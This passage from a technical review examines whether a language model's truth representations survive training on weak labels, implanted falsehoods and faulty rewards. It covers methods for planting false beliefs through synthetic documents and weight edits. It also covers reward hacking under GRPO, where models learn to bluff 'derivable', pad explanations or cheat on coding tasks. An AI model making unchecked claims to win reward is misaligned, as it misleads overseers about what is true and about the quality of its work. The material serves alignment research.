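The gap between suppression and loss was much shorter here than in the grammar, and 1,000 steps is not an unusual length for fine-tuning. It's also unclear whether noise caused the loss, because the researchers compared learning rates only in the grammar. A steady gradient may instead have changed the French representations as training used the model's limited capacity to improve its English.

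The evidence from larger models is limited. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters for up to 30,000 steps on Python code that used only one style of indentation or string formatting. They found a similar separation only in some cases. A formatting style is also much simpler to represent than whether a statement is true.

Many fine-tuning runs may never reach the slow phase. Learning rates usually fall during training, which slows random drift more than steady movement. For example, if the rate follows a cosine curve from its peak to zero, the average squared rate is 3/8 of the squared peak. Noise then takes about 2.7 times as many steps to move the weights as far as it would if the rate stayed at its peak. Halving the peak has a larger effect, quadrupling the number of steps.

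With LoRA, weight decay usually shrinks only the added update, which pulls the model back towards its original state. But LoRA does not guarantee less forgetting. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less of the new material than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more of the old. Neither study tested whether a truth signal survives longer under LoRA.

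### Why false labels may act differently

The noise account assumes that the average gradient neither protects nor damages the old representations. If tracking the truth helps the model predict the labels, training could protect them, because any drift that weakens the truth signal would raise the loss, and the next updates would counteract the drift.

False labels can instead steadily train a model away from an old representation. The closest test of this in the grammar experiments replaced all the rules at one level with new random ones, so that a pair could now stand for a different symbol. The models' activations soon became less sensitive to the hidden symbols near and above the changed level. The models then learned the new associations one level at a time, much more slowly than this initial change. Luo and colleagues caution that they tested the activations only with the new grammar,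 so the old representations might have survived in some form. Even so, representations may stay intact for a long period only if the new data does not contradict what the model has already learned.

A model could also lose old knowledge because it lacks room to store new information alongside it. Marek and colleagues found that small models trained close to their storage limit could not learn new text without forgetting some of the old. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A million random "true" or "false" labels contain at most a million bits, while a model with a billion parameters could hold 2 to 4 billion. Memorising the labels would use no more than 0.05% of that capacity, so a lack of space is unlikely to make a large model forget the correct answers.

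### Forgetting that reverses itself

A model's accuracy can also collapse because it has stopped applying its stored knowledge to a particular task. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) called this "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and then to answer questions about them. When they trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

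To test whether the model had kept the old facts, the researchers briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining did not include the facts for the second half, so the model could answer those questions only if it still stored them. When they did this after the initial collapse, accuracy returned to almost 100%. After 62,500 steps of training on the new people, it still returned to 96%, so masking accounted for nearly all of the loss.

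The run lasted 62,500 steps, but the learning rate was only 0.000005. If noise moved the weights as it did in the grammar study, the drift would match at most 156 steps at that study's usual rate of 0.0001, because (0.000005/0.0001)² × 62,500 ≈ 156. The models are too different for an exact comparison, but the 96% figure is weak evidence about what happens in the slow phase.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that forgotten facts can return without retraining on any of them. They taught a transformer about two groups of invented people, with a separate set of answers for each group's hometowns and other details. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's set. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly.

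The collapse occurs because questions about different people share wording, so their activations have a component in common. Let α be the overlap between a new fact's question and an old fact's question, measured on their inputs to a layer. When an update corrects the new fact by subtracting the error δ from its activation, it also moves the old fact's activation by about −αδ. If all the new answers come from one set, the errors have the same direction, so every old fact's activation moves the same way.

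For example, the model might give the correct answer to an old fact a score of 5, another answer from the same set 3, and the best answer from the other set 2. If the common shift adds 4 to every answer in the other set, that set's best answer rises to 6 and outranks the correct one. The correct answer still ranks first within its own set, and subtracting the shift makes it first overall again. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from their transformer's answer scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

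The recovery depends on a normalisation step that rescales each activation to a fixed size. When the activations have a large common shift, the details of individual facts make up a smaller share of the rescaled result. Those details are eventually needed to tell the new people apart, so training shrinks the shift, which makes the old facts accessible again. Meanwhile, changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating.

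The recovery doesn't always happen. When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on invented people with random details, its recall of old facts collapsed and recovered in the same way. When they used real products and their manufacturers, recall kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift remained useful. Most of the old knowledge was still in the model, since removing the strongest single direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts. Removing a random direction made no difference.

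If a weak supervisor makes predictable errors, its labels may resemble the product data. A shared shift towards the supervisor's answers would then keep lowering the loss, so correct answers could stay hidden for as long as training continued. This extrapolates from one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways.

The slow decline in Palit and colleagues' simplified model has a different cause from the decline in the grammar. The model's answer to each old fact gradually moves towards the answers to new facts with similar inputs. The average gradient drives this change without any need for noise, so a tenfold lower learning rate would delay the loss of old facts only about tenfold. Training on false labels also adds new associations, so the hundredfold delay in the grammar may be too optimistic an estimate for it.

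### Measuring loss against what was learned

Research on continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn, has long compared forgetting in outputs with forgetting in representations. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures forgetting in representations by refitting a linear probe after the network has learned another task and checking how far the probe's accuracy has dropped. The drop is often small even when the network's own answers have become much worse.

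Hess (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argues that small drops in probe accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a probe scores 60% before a network learns a task, 70% just afterwards and 61% after the network has moved on. The drop is only 9 points, but it erases nine tenths of the gain from learning the task. Measured this way, forgetting tended to be about as catastrophic in representations as in outputs. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated the experiment with an image classifier and also found that probe accuracy soon returned to its pre-task level.

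The same problem affects truth probes. If a probe could reach an AUROC of 0.60 from the statements' wording alone, a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 would mean that all the relevant knowledge was gone, even though the probe still did better than chance.

Results from pretrained networks are more encouraging. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, trained image classifiers on successive tasks and found that pretrained ones lost almost none of their probe accuracy. However, they measured the absolute drop, which could be small because pretraining had already provided most of the useful features and each task added little that the network could lose. A general truth direction also comes from broad pretraining, so it may be similarly robust, but this doesn't guarantee that individual facts survive.

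### Collapse onto the labels

Long training can also damage the truth signal by making the last layers represent only the labels. When a classifier keeps training after it has fitted every label, the last-layer activations of examples with the same label tend to converge on a single point. Researchers call this neural collapse. If a supervisor labels both a true statement and a false one "true", complete collapse would give them identical last-layer activations, and no probe at that layer could tell them apart.

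Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that the collapse is less complete than it appears. They merged ten kinds of image into five labels, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for instance, shared a label. Early in training, the activations formed ten groups, which later shrank into five tight clusters. Each cluster still contained two smaller ones, which remained distinct even after 1,000 passes over the data. By grouping nearby activations and fitting a linear classifier to the groups, they recovered the original ten kinds with over 93% accuracy on new images.

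A probe can use such small differences because separation depends on the distance between groups relative to the spread within them. Two groups 0.01 apart are easy to separate if each has a spread of 0.002. A weak supervisor's "true" label similarly combines true statements with the false ones it accepts, but a true statement and a false one may differ by a single word, whereas an aeroplane looks very different from a dog.

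Random label errors affect the last layers differently, by spreading out the activations within each class. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, trained image classifiers on two classes for 200 passes through the data, with 2.5% to 40% label noise. To memorise a wrong label, a network has to move that image's activation away from those of similar images. Doing so also spread out the activations of images the network had not seen. The more a network memorised, the more its activations spread, which makes the classes harder to separate.

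Collapse should affect earlier layers less. Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found that collapse is generally stronger in deeper layers. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks trained with more corrupted labels need more layers before their activations separate by class. Both results come from image classifiers, but they fit the addition experiment by Du and colleagues, in which the correct digit remained readable one layer before the memorised digit became dominant.

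Lanzillotta and colleagues used neural collapse to calculate how information from old tasks fades. In their theory, updates late in training act only along the directions that separate the current labels. Any old information outside those directions stays frozen unless weight decay shrinks it. After t steps, its average size has fallen to

(1 − ηλ)^t

of what it was. This is the same rate at which weight decay alone shrinks a weight. Whether the old classes remain separable also depends on how much other variation is left.

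If the training data includes some old examples, the theory instead guarantees a lasting separation between the classes proportional to π²/(1 − π)², where π is the share of the old structure that these examples preserve. This ratio is 1 when π is 0.5 but only 0.012 when π is 0.1, so the guarantee can be very weak. In experiments, a small number of old examples kept the classes separable, but restoring the network's answers took many more. Mixing a few trustworthy labels into weak ones might therefore protect a truth signal even when there are too few to correct the output.

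### The missing long run

No published experiment appears to have tracked a truth probe through very long training on weak labels. The closest studies each lack part of this setup.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* includes the longest run on weak labels. A small network trained for 10,000 passes over 20,000 examples labelled by a weaker network that was 85% accurate. Its accuracy on new examples rose early and later declined, but the experiment tested only its answers. *Layer of Truth* (2025) follows language models through several checkpoints of training on false text, but covers a limited set of facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a truth probe, but only before and after a short round of fine-tuning.

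*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) follows truth probes over much longer training, though on ordinary data. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the error of a refit probe fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining to 0.111 in the finished base model, and post-training reduced it further. So a very large number of updates can strengthen the truth signal when that signal helps the model fit its training data.

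A higher learning rate would shorten the missing experiment. Raising the rate tenfold should cut the steps needed for the same drift to a hundredth if noise erodes the truth signal, but only to about a tenth if the labels themselves erode it. Comparing several rates could help identify the cause, provided researchers refit the probes at each checkpoint. They would also have to test for relearning, since Palit and colleagues found that higher rates also deepen the temporary collapse.

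## Can repeated falsehoods overwrite the particular facts they contradict?

Slow drift can erode a representation that the training data never mentions, but a repeated falsehood can act much faster because it pushes directly against one stored fact. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of France and "Marseille" 0.01, and a training text says Marseille. The gradient of the loss with respect to each answer's score is the model's probability for that answer, minus 1 if the answer is the label. The update therefore pushes the score for Marseille up with a strength of 0.99 and the score for Paris down with a strength of 0.95. The remaining downward push of 0.04 is spread across all other words.

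Each repetition of a falsehood pushes the model in the same direction until the model has learned it, so the effects add up instead of mostly cancelling out like those of random noise.

Training on a falsehood directly penalizes only the model's output, so a model can learn to give the false answer without losing the fact. Training could add a new association that outweighs the old one, or change only the late layers that produce the answer. If some of the text still states the fact correctly, training also favors keeping both versions. With 90% false text, the loss is lowest when the model gives the falsehood nine times the probability of the truth, so predicting the other 10% still requires the correct answer.

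### Fifty-two facts and their false versions

In a direct test reported in *Layer of Truth*, researchers paired 52 well-known facts with plausible falsehoods, such as that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal. They wrote both versions in several styles, including news stories, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on these texts alone for about 12,000 steps of four texts each, or roughly 900 texts per fact. Depending on the run, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the texts were false.

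The table shows how often the models gave the false answer and, for the 3-billion-parameter model, the correct answer's score minus the false answer's at the last layer, averaged over the facts. For comparison, the third column gives this difference for a model that exactly matches the mix of texts, assuming the same mix for every fact.

| False texts | False answers | Score difference that matches the texts | Measured score difference |
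|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 2.2 | about 3 to 4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −2.2 | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | no lower limit | −7.3 |

With 10% false texts, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 64% of questions correctly and 8% falsely, and its other answers matched neither version. Among the answers that matched either version, about one in nine was false, which is close to the share of false texts. With more false texts, the average score leaned further towards the falsehoods than their share of the texts would predict. Results varied a lot between facts, and some facts were not overwritten even when every text contradicted them.

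Preferences often stayed stable for a long time, then flipped between one checkpoint and the next. When all the texts were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 80 texts per fact. A sudden flip can result from a gradual change inside the model. If the score difference falls steadily from 5 to −5, the preferred answer still changes all at once when the difference passes zero.

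The researchers applied a logit lens to each layer to find out where the preference changed. On the question about the fastest animal, the trained model still favoured "cheetah" through layer 24 of 36. It switched to "tiger" around layer 28 and ended with "tiger" 11.5 points ahead. On a question about zebras, the preference switched as early as layer 9, but on average the reversal was concentrated in layers 25 to 36.

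### A changed preference or a lost fact?

The researchers conclude that repeated false text can overwrite factual knowledge, but their measurements show only which of two answers each layer favours. A layer where "tiger" outscores "cheetah" could still carry the information that "cheetah" is correct. Detecting that information would require a probe fitted with correct labels, which the study did not use.

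The logit lens is especially uninformative about the middle layers, because it detects only information that the final output stage can already turn into words. The average score difference there was near zero even after 100 steps, before most preferences had flipped, so the lens could hardly have detected a loss. In an appendix, the researchers suggest that the training may disrupt how the model selects an answer rather than destroy what it has stored.

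They also patched activations from a clean model into the trained one at the end of the question. This corrected up to 56.8% of the flipped answers and worked best in late layers.

This result fits both interpretations, because a late patch would supply the fact if training had erased it from the earlier layers, and would undo the late layers' effect if only those layers had changed. The answers that patching did not correct are also ambiguous, since later layers may have changed too, or the clean model may have favoured the correct answer only weakly. Copying activations from the trained model's middle layers into the clean model would test more directly whether the fact survived.

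The researchers say that patching helped less when a model strongly preferred the falsehood, but the correlations they report would imply that it helped more. The score difference, which is low when a model strongly prefers the falsehood, correlated negatively with the improvement from patching (−0.58 and −0.74).

In another test, researchers asked models to explain their false answers. Early in training, one model explained that helium's atomic number is 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". The researchers interpret such explanations as a sign that the internal representation had changed. But the prompt contained the wrong answer and an instruction to justify it, so a model that still represented the correct answer might have given the same explanation.

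After training on English texts, the models answered fewer questions correctly in both English and Russian, but in Russian their answers more often matched neither the true nor the false version. If training had cleanly replaced a single record of each fact shared by both languages, the models should have given the same falsehood in both. At least part of the change was therefore specific to English.

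The training also caused more general damage. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.53 to between 0.37 and 0.41. A control model trained on correct texts lost about as much (0.15 to 0.17), so at this size the narrow range of texts is a more likely cause than the falsehoods the researchers blame. The researchers did not report the same control for the 7-billion-parameter model, which lost more.

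### Falsehoods taught through documents

Slocum and colleagues tested a wider range of falsehoods and looked for the truth signal directly. They implanted 24, one at a time. Some, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, blatantly contradicted basic knowledge. Others were subtle technical errors or false accounts of events from before or after the model's original training data ended.

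After document training, the truth probe mostly scored the falsehoods as true. It often did the same when the researchers gave the model only a persuasive prompt and left its weights unchanged. A prompt cannot delete anything from the weights, so in those cases the original fact must still have been stored. A reversed probe score therefore doesn't prove that training has overwritten a fact.

Prompted models often stopped asserting the falsehood when a second model argued against it over several turns, but models trained on documents usually kept asserting it, even when told that they had just been fine-tuned on something false. Longer reasoning made little difference. This suggests that document training changes more than what a model says, although a model could also keep asserting a falsehood while still storing the original fact.

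Some transcripts contain evidence that training did not erase the original fact. The model trained on the inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text. A Qwen3-32B model trained to think that cakes bake at 450°F mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, then chose 450°F anyway.

Blatant falsehoods were the least durable, and models were more likely to reject them under scrutiny. The strongest evidence that a falsehood can become indistinguishable from knowledge comes from a smaller model in which Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts. The stricter probe they fitted to this model did not flag any of the false events dated after the original training data, and it missed three of the five dated before it.

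Falsehoods about the later events are weak evidence about overwriting, since the model had no stored fact for them to contradict. The remaining evidence is three falsehoods that clearly conflicted with the model's earlier training but that the probe still classified as true. Even for these, the probe tested whether the model represented the falsehood as false, not whether it could still recover the original account.

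*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different falsehood. It then measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the middle layers while a model gave an answer based on a falsehood. These words surfaced for other falsehoods but not for the one the model had been trained on, so the training had not switched off this signal for falsehoods in general.

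### Old answers that come back

Some methods make a new answer more likely by changing selected weights directly, without training on documents. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited facts this way and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks. They used one such method, AlphaEdit, to edit 10,000 facts in Llama 2, and the new answer became more probable than the original for 87% of them. After LoRA fine-tuning on commonsense questions, this share fell to 38%.

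If the edits had erased the original answers and fine-tuning had then erased the new ones, the model should have favored neither by much, and the figure should have been nearer 50%. The lower result suggests that many original answers survived the edits, though some may have been easier to guess from the wording. The effect also depended heavily on the model. With the same number of edits in the older GPT-J, the figure stayed at 99% after LoRA fine-tuning.

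Slocum and colleagues found that AlphaEdit, a direct editing method, was much worse than document training at getting models to use a new fact in related tasks. The decay that Cheng and colleagues observed may therefore be a weakness of direct edits. Repeating their test on falsehoods taught through documents would show whether unrelated training can also restore the original facts in that case.

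### Why some falsehoods take hold

The form of the training text affects how widely a model applies a falsehood. Slocum and colleagues compared training on 40,000 paraphrases of one description with training on 40,000 varied documents about the same falsehood. Both were about equally effective when the researchers asked the models about the falsehood directly, but the varied documents were much better at getting models to apply it elsewhere, such as when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs from the temperature of its ovens.

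Synthetic conversations implanted false beliefs about as well as documents did when the model learned to predict both the user's questions and the assistant's replies, but less well when it learned to predict only the replies. Contradictions between documents weakened the effect, while the apparent credibility of the people and institutions quoted in them made little difference. The experiments in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also suggest that bare answers are a weak way to implant a belief, since adding more short question-and-answer pairs did not make models act on a falsehood more often.

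These results fit the contrast Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found between ordinary wrong answers and answers written to fit a coherent false world. A model can learn a bare wrong answer as a response to one kind of question. Training on varied documents rewards the model for using the falsehood in explanations, calculations and predictions about other things, which makes it harder to confine the change to the output. Weak labels are often bare answers, so they may do less damage to stored facts than the same number of documents would.

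Falsehoods also take hold better when the model already finds them plausible. Before training, Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure how much probability the original model gave to each falsehood. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation (r²) in how well the falsehoods later took hold. A weak supervisor's mistakes are often plausible, so overwriting is a greater concern for weak-to-strong training than it would seem from the failures with blatant falsehoods.

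The number of repetitions needed depends on how plausible the falsehood is. Models typically began to favour a falsehood after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For the more plausible falsehoods, repeating a smaller set of documents worked as well as using many different ones. For one blatant falsehood, the model endorsed it 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% of the time when 2,000 repeated documents replaced them.

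The relevant measure is how much of the text about each particular fact is false. Few of the ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues mixed into the training data would have mentioned the implanted topic, so nearly everything the model read about it was false. *Layer of Truth* included correct texts about the same facts in most of its runs, and the models in those runs gave fewer false answers when at least half the texts were correct.

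A supervisor can be right on 90% of all questions and still be wrong every time one particular fact comes up. A thousand wrong labels might each contradict a different fact once, but if they all came from a single misconception, they could push the model away from one fact as strongly as the pure false text did in the experiments, even though the supervisor's overall accuracy would be the same.

### When the damage spreads

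Training a model on one falsehood can affect its answers about other topics. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested whether models could tell real people, places and things from fictional ones. Models trained on documents about a single falsehood lost much of this ability, although their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The real-or-fictional test measured the models' answers, so their activations may have kept the distinction.

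A smaller experiment on Llama 3 models suggests that the general truth signal can weaken too. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe on an 8-billion-parameter model gave true statements an average probability of 0.90 of being true and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. After LoRA fine-tuning on documents about one of three blatant falsehoods, the gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78. After fine-tuning on either of two sets of ordinary dialogue, it was 0.88 or 0.89. The gap also shrank when the probes were refit after fine-tuning, so a rotation of the truth direction can't be the only cause.

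Training on correct mathematical reasoning also lowered the gap, to 0.75, a larger drop than one of the three falsehoods caused. Much of the change could therefore come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text. The experiment used only 40 test statements and compared average probabilities, which can move closer together while every true statement still ranks above every false one. It gives some reason to suspect general damage, but little indication of how much information a model would lose.

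*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares training a model to play historical characters with training it on harmful medical advice. Training on harmful advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in many other areas.

For the characters, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions answered in the voice of figures such as Darwin. They then tested falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the claim that a luminous aether carries light waves. For the model trained on medical advice, they tested false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. They refitted a truth probe on each model and scaled its scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true statement scored 1.

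Character training moved the falsehoods only 0.05 towards the true end of this scale, even though the model played its roles convincingly. Training on harmful advice moved the statements about atrocities by 0.28, although the training examples were about medicine. The shift was even larger when measured with the frozen probe from the original model, so refitting did not create the effect. However, some of these statements are moral judgements as much as factual claims, and the probe may have measured approval as well as truth.

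By contrast, the same model's probe scores for simple falsehoods about ordinary facts, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", changed by only 0.01. Yet when the researchers presented such falsehoods as the model's own answers and then challenged them, the model often did not retract them. The false answers had become harder to correct even though their probe scores had hardly changed, which is closer to masking than to overwriting.

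Training on the harmful advice also rotated the truth direction. The probes fitted before and after training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, or an angle of 55 degrees. For character training, Sturgeon and colleagues report 0.97, or 14 degrees, but they measured it at an earlier layer. At the later layer, character training had an average similarity of 0.82, so part of the contrast comes from the choice of layer.

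A larger rotation didn't always go with a larger change in what looked true. A more intensive form of character training first taught the model to prefer in-character answers, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. This rotated the truth direction even further, to a similarity of 0.40, but the shift on falsehoods the character would have believed was smaller than the shift caused by harmful advice. After the harmful-advice training, refit probes still separated true and false statements well, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 across three model families, so the general truth signal had moved but was still present.

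Harmful advice might have had a larger effect simply because the model saw more of it. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues trained more models on equal numbers of examples with the same settings, with the mathematician Ada Lovelace as the character. The table shows how far the falsehoods moved towards the true end of the scale.

| Examples | Model | Character training | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
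| 4,000 | Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| 7,049 | Qwen3 8B | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| 7,049 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.17 | 0.44 |

Training on harmful advice had the larger effect in three of the four comparisons, so the number of examples does not explain the whole difference. But the check used only one character, and the two kinds of training were still tested on different statements. More examples also increased the effect of character training on Llama, from almost nothing to 0.17.

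The effect of harmful advice also grew with more training. In a Llama model trained on three harmful datasets, the scores of the statements about atrocities moved by 0.51, compared with 0.28 in the model trained on medical advice alone. In the most heavily trained models, plain factual falsehoods began to score as truer too, even though the training texts never contradicted the corresponding facts.

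## Does reinforcement learning on a faulty reward erase the truth signal?

In reinforcement learning, errors enter the reward when the grader, which scores the model's answers, rewards claims it can't check. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and names an input on which the program fails, the grader can confirm this by running the program. But passing a set of tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, so a grader that rewards "correct" whenever the program passes its tests also rewards that answer for every buggy program the tests miss.

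### Eight answers to one question

Suppose the program is buggy and GRPO samples eight answers. Four say "correct" and earn 0.5 each without a check. The other four say "buggy" and give an input meant to make the program fail. Three of these inputs do, earning 0.6 each, and the fourth doesn't, earning nothing. The average reward is 0.475, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus this average. GRPO makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

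| Answer | Number | Reward each | Advantage each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" (false) | 4 | 0.5 | +0.025 | +0.100 |
| "Buggy", input works | 3 | 0.6 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| "Buggy", input fails | 1 | 0 | −0.475 | −0.475 |

A working input earns more reward than the false answer, but the one failure outweighs the three successes, so the "buggy" answers have a total advantage of −0.1. The update therefore makes the model more likely to call this program correct.

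*Honesty Is a Race* gives the average push towards the honest verdict over many such groups:

(n − 1) h(1 − h)(pr − b)

Here n is the number of answers, h the probability of the honest verdict, p the share of honest attempts that pass the check, r the reward for passing and b the reward for the unchecked claim. The sign depends only on whether pr is larger than b. In the example, pr is 0.45 and b is 0.5, so the model learns to make the unchecked claim. Many versions of GRPO divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, which can change this threshold.

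The push is weaker when the answers disagree less. In the example, it is −0.0875 when h is 0.5 and −0.0035 when h is 0.01. At the lower value, all eight answers are false in 92% of groups. Those answers all earn the same reward, 0.5, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

Identical rewards within a group could protect the truth signal in a long run. Under supervised training, noise from individual batches keeps moving the weights after the model has learned the labels. A group with identical rewards adds neither a learning signal nor noise, so the weights should nearly stop changing in a fully collapsed run. But a few questions with mixed answers could keep them moving, especially because the Adam optimiser scales up small gradients. Graders that give fine-grained scores rarely give all eight answers the same reward, so with such graders the weights would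 keep changing.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. A program calculated exactly which features of the request had mattered. When the reward checked only the words "allow" or "block", nearly every answer soon earned full marks, and 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal. The accuracy of the explanations hardly changed, from 0.731 to 0.714.

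Another faulty reward checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three mattered. Its score under this reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average. Random errors in the checker only weakened the learning signal, which fits the earlier finding that predictable errors compete with the truth better than random ones. These measurements cover only outputs, so the model that padded its explanations may still have represented which features mattered.

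### Learning to bluff on a logic task

Bottman and Oblomkov examined the internals of models that had learned to bluff. In the main task of *Honesty Is a Race*, the model is given facts and rules and must decide whether a goal follows from them. It answers "derivable" and gives a proof, or "underivable" and lists everything that does follow. A program can check either answer, but the researchers gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate a claim that no grader can check. They made each underivable problem by changing one item in one rule of a derivable problem, so the model could not infer the answer from the number of rules.

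They started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had fine-tuned on the task. It recognised 99% of underivable problems, and 77% of its lists were valid. The formula predicts that honesty will survive if pr/b is above 1. When pr/b was 0.80, the share of underivable problems the model recognised fell to zero within 60 steps. When it was 1.07, the share was 94% and 96% after 100 steps in two runs. The researchers tested seven combinations of model and task, including two models that judged code, and no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

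Slightly below 1, a model can still recover if practice makes its honest attempts succeed more often. All four runs at 0.95 recovered this way. Four comparison runs all collapsed. In those runs, the researchers rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the same average rate, so getting better at the task did not increase the reward.

### A shift along the probe's direction

Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe classified 99% of held-out problems correctly. They then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

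The frozen probe still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. But with its original cutoff, where any score above zero means "derivable", it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable, much as the models now did. Underivable problems had average scores between 2 and 13 in the collapsed models, compared with −18 to −9 in models that stayed honest. Derivable problems in the collapsed models averaged between 22 and 27.

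Training had therefore moved the underivable problems along the probe's direction, past the cutoff but not as far as the derivable problems. This is the pattern expected from masking, combined with a cutoff that no longer separates the two groups.

The signal weakened somewhat, with the lowest AUROC, 0.92, in the run that rewarded honesty least. Two layers earlier, frozen probes scored at least 0.99 in all ten models, so most of the weakening was close to the output. Refit probes classified 97.5% to 98.8% of the 240 test problems correctly, and even the lowest result was only three or four problems worse than before training. On a harder version of the task, refit probes were about as accurate on six collapsed models as on the original, at roughly 90%.

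The researchers did not edit the activations, so the signal could have been readable without affecting the output. Some recoveries suggest that it could still affect the output. In one run at a ratio of 0.95, the model recognised 6% of underivable problems after 80 steps but 81% after 120. A coding model that had stopped recognising any buggy programs later recognised 39% of them, while still calling 97% of correct programs correct. The researchers did not compare either recovery with a model learning the distinction for the first time, so both are weaker evidence than a controlled relearning test.

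The probe results come from one 3-billion-parameter model on one synthetic task, with a linear probe at one token position. The ten collapsed runs lasted 100 to 160 steps, and no run in the study exceeded 200. The learning rate was also very low, at 0.0000005. Even if a weight moved in the same direction at every step, 160 steps would move it by about 0.00008, less than it could move in a single step in the grammar experiments where noise eventually eroded representations. These runs therefore provide almost no evidence about gradual loss of the truth signal.

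The reward also encouraged the models to keep working out what followed from the rules, since a valid proof earned 1 and an unproved claim only 0.6. The prompt contained everything needed to find the answer, as it did in the game where reward-trained models lied about a bit stated in the prompt. Training might more easily erase a fact stored in the weights.

### Other signals change more

Two other studies found larger changes after GRPO, but neither used a truth probe or a deliberately faulty reward. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* used a probe to read the task a prompt had assigned to each name. For example, a prompt might contain the name "lock" paired with the task "balance", then distracting text, then a question about which task goes with "lock". The model was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that its developers had trained with GRPO on code.

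The refit probe also lost accuracy, but only about half as much as the frozen one. In a separate test over 2,400 steps, the model's own accuracy with ten pairs in the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a refit probe's accuracy showed no clear trend. Lists of paired words were of no obvious use for earning the coding reward, so these results may be better evidence about unrewarded information than about information that a reward works against.

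Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on school mathematics. Nabi fitted a probe on each model to separate 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions. Both probes had an AUROC of 1.00, but their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.445, an angle of about 64 degrees. The difference between the two groups' average activations had rotated almost as much, with a cosine similarity of 0.453 between the models.

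With 400 examples and 1,024 numbers in each activation, many directions can separate the groups perfectly, so the fitting could explain part of the difference between the probes. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the averages gave a similar result. However, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.991, so the refit probe's perfect score, like those of Laubrock's authorship probes, is weak evidence about factual knowledge.

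*Honesty Is a Race* cites a closer test by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. Probes refit for that kind of task still separated cheating code from honest code, but probes refit to detect deception in general did much worse. A narrow signal may therefore survive reinforcement learning better than a general one.

### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

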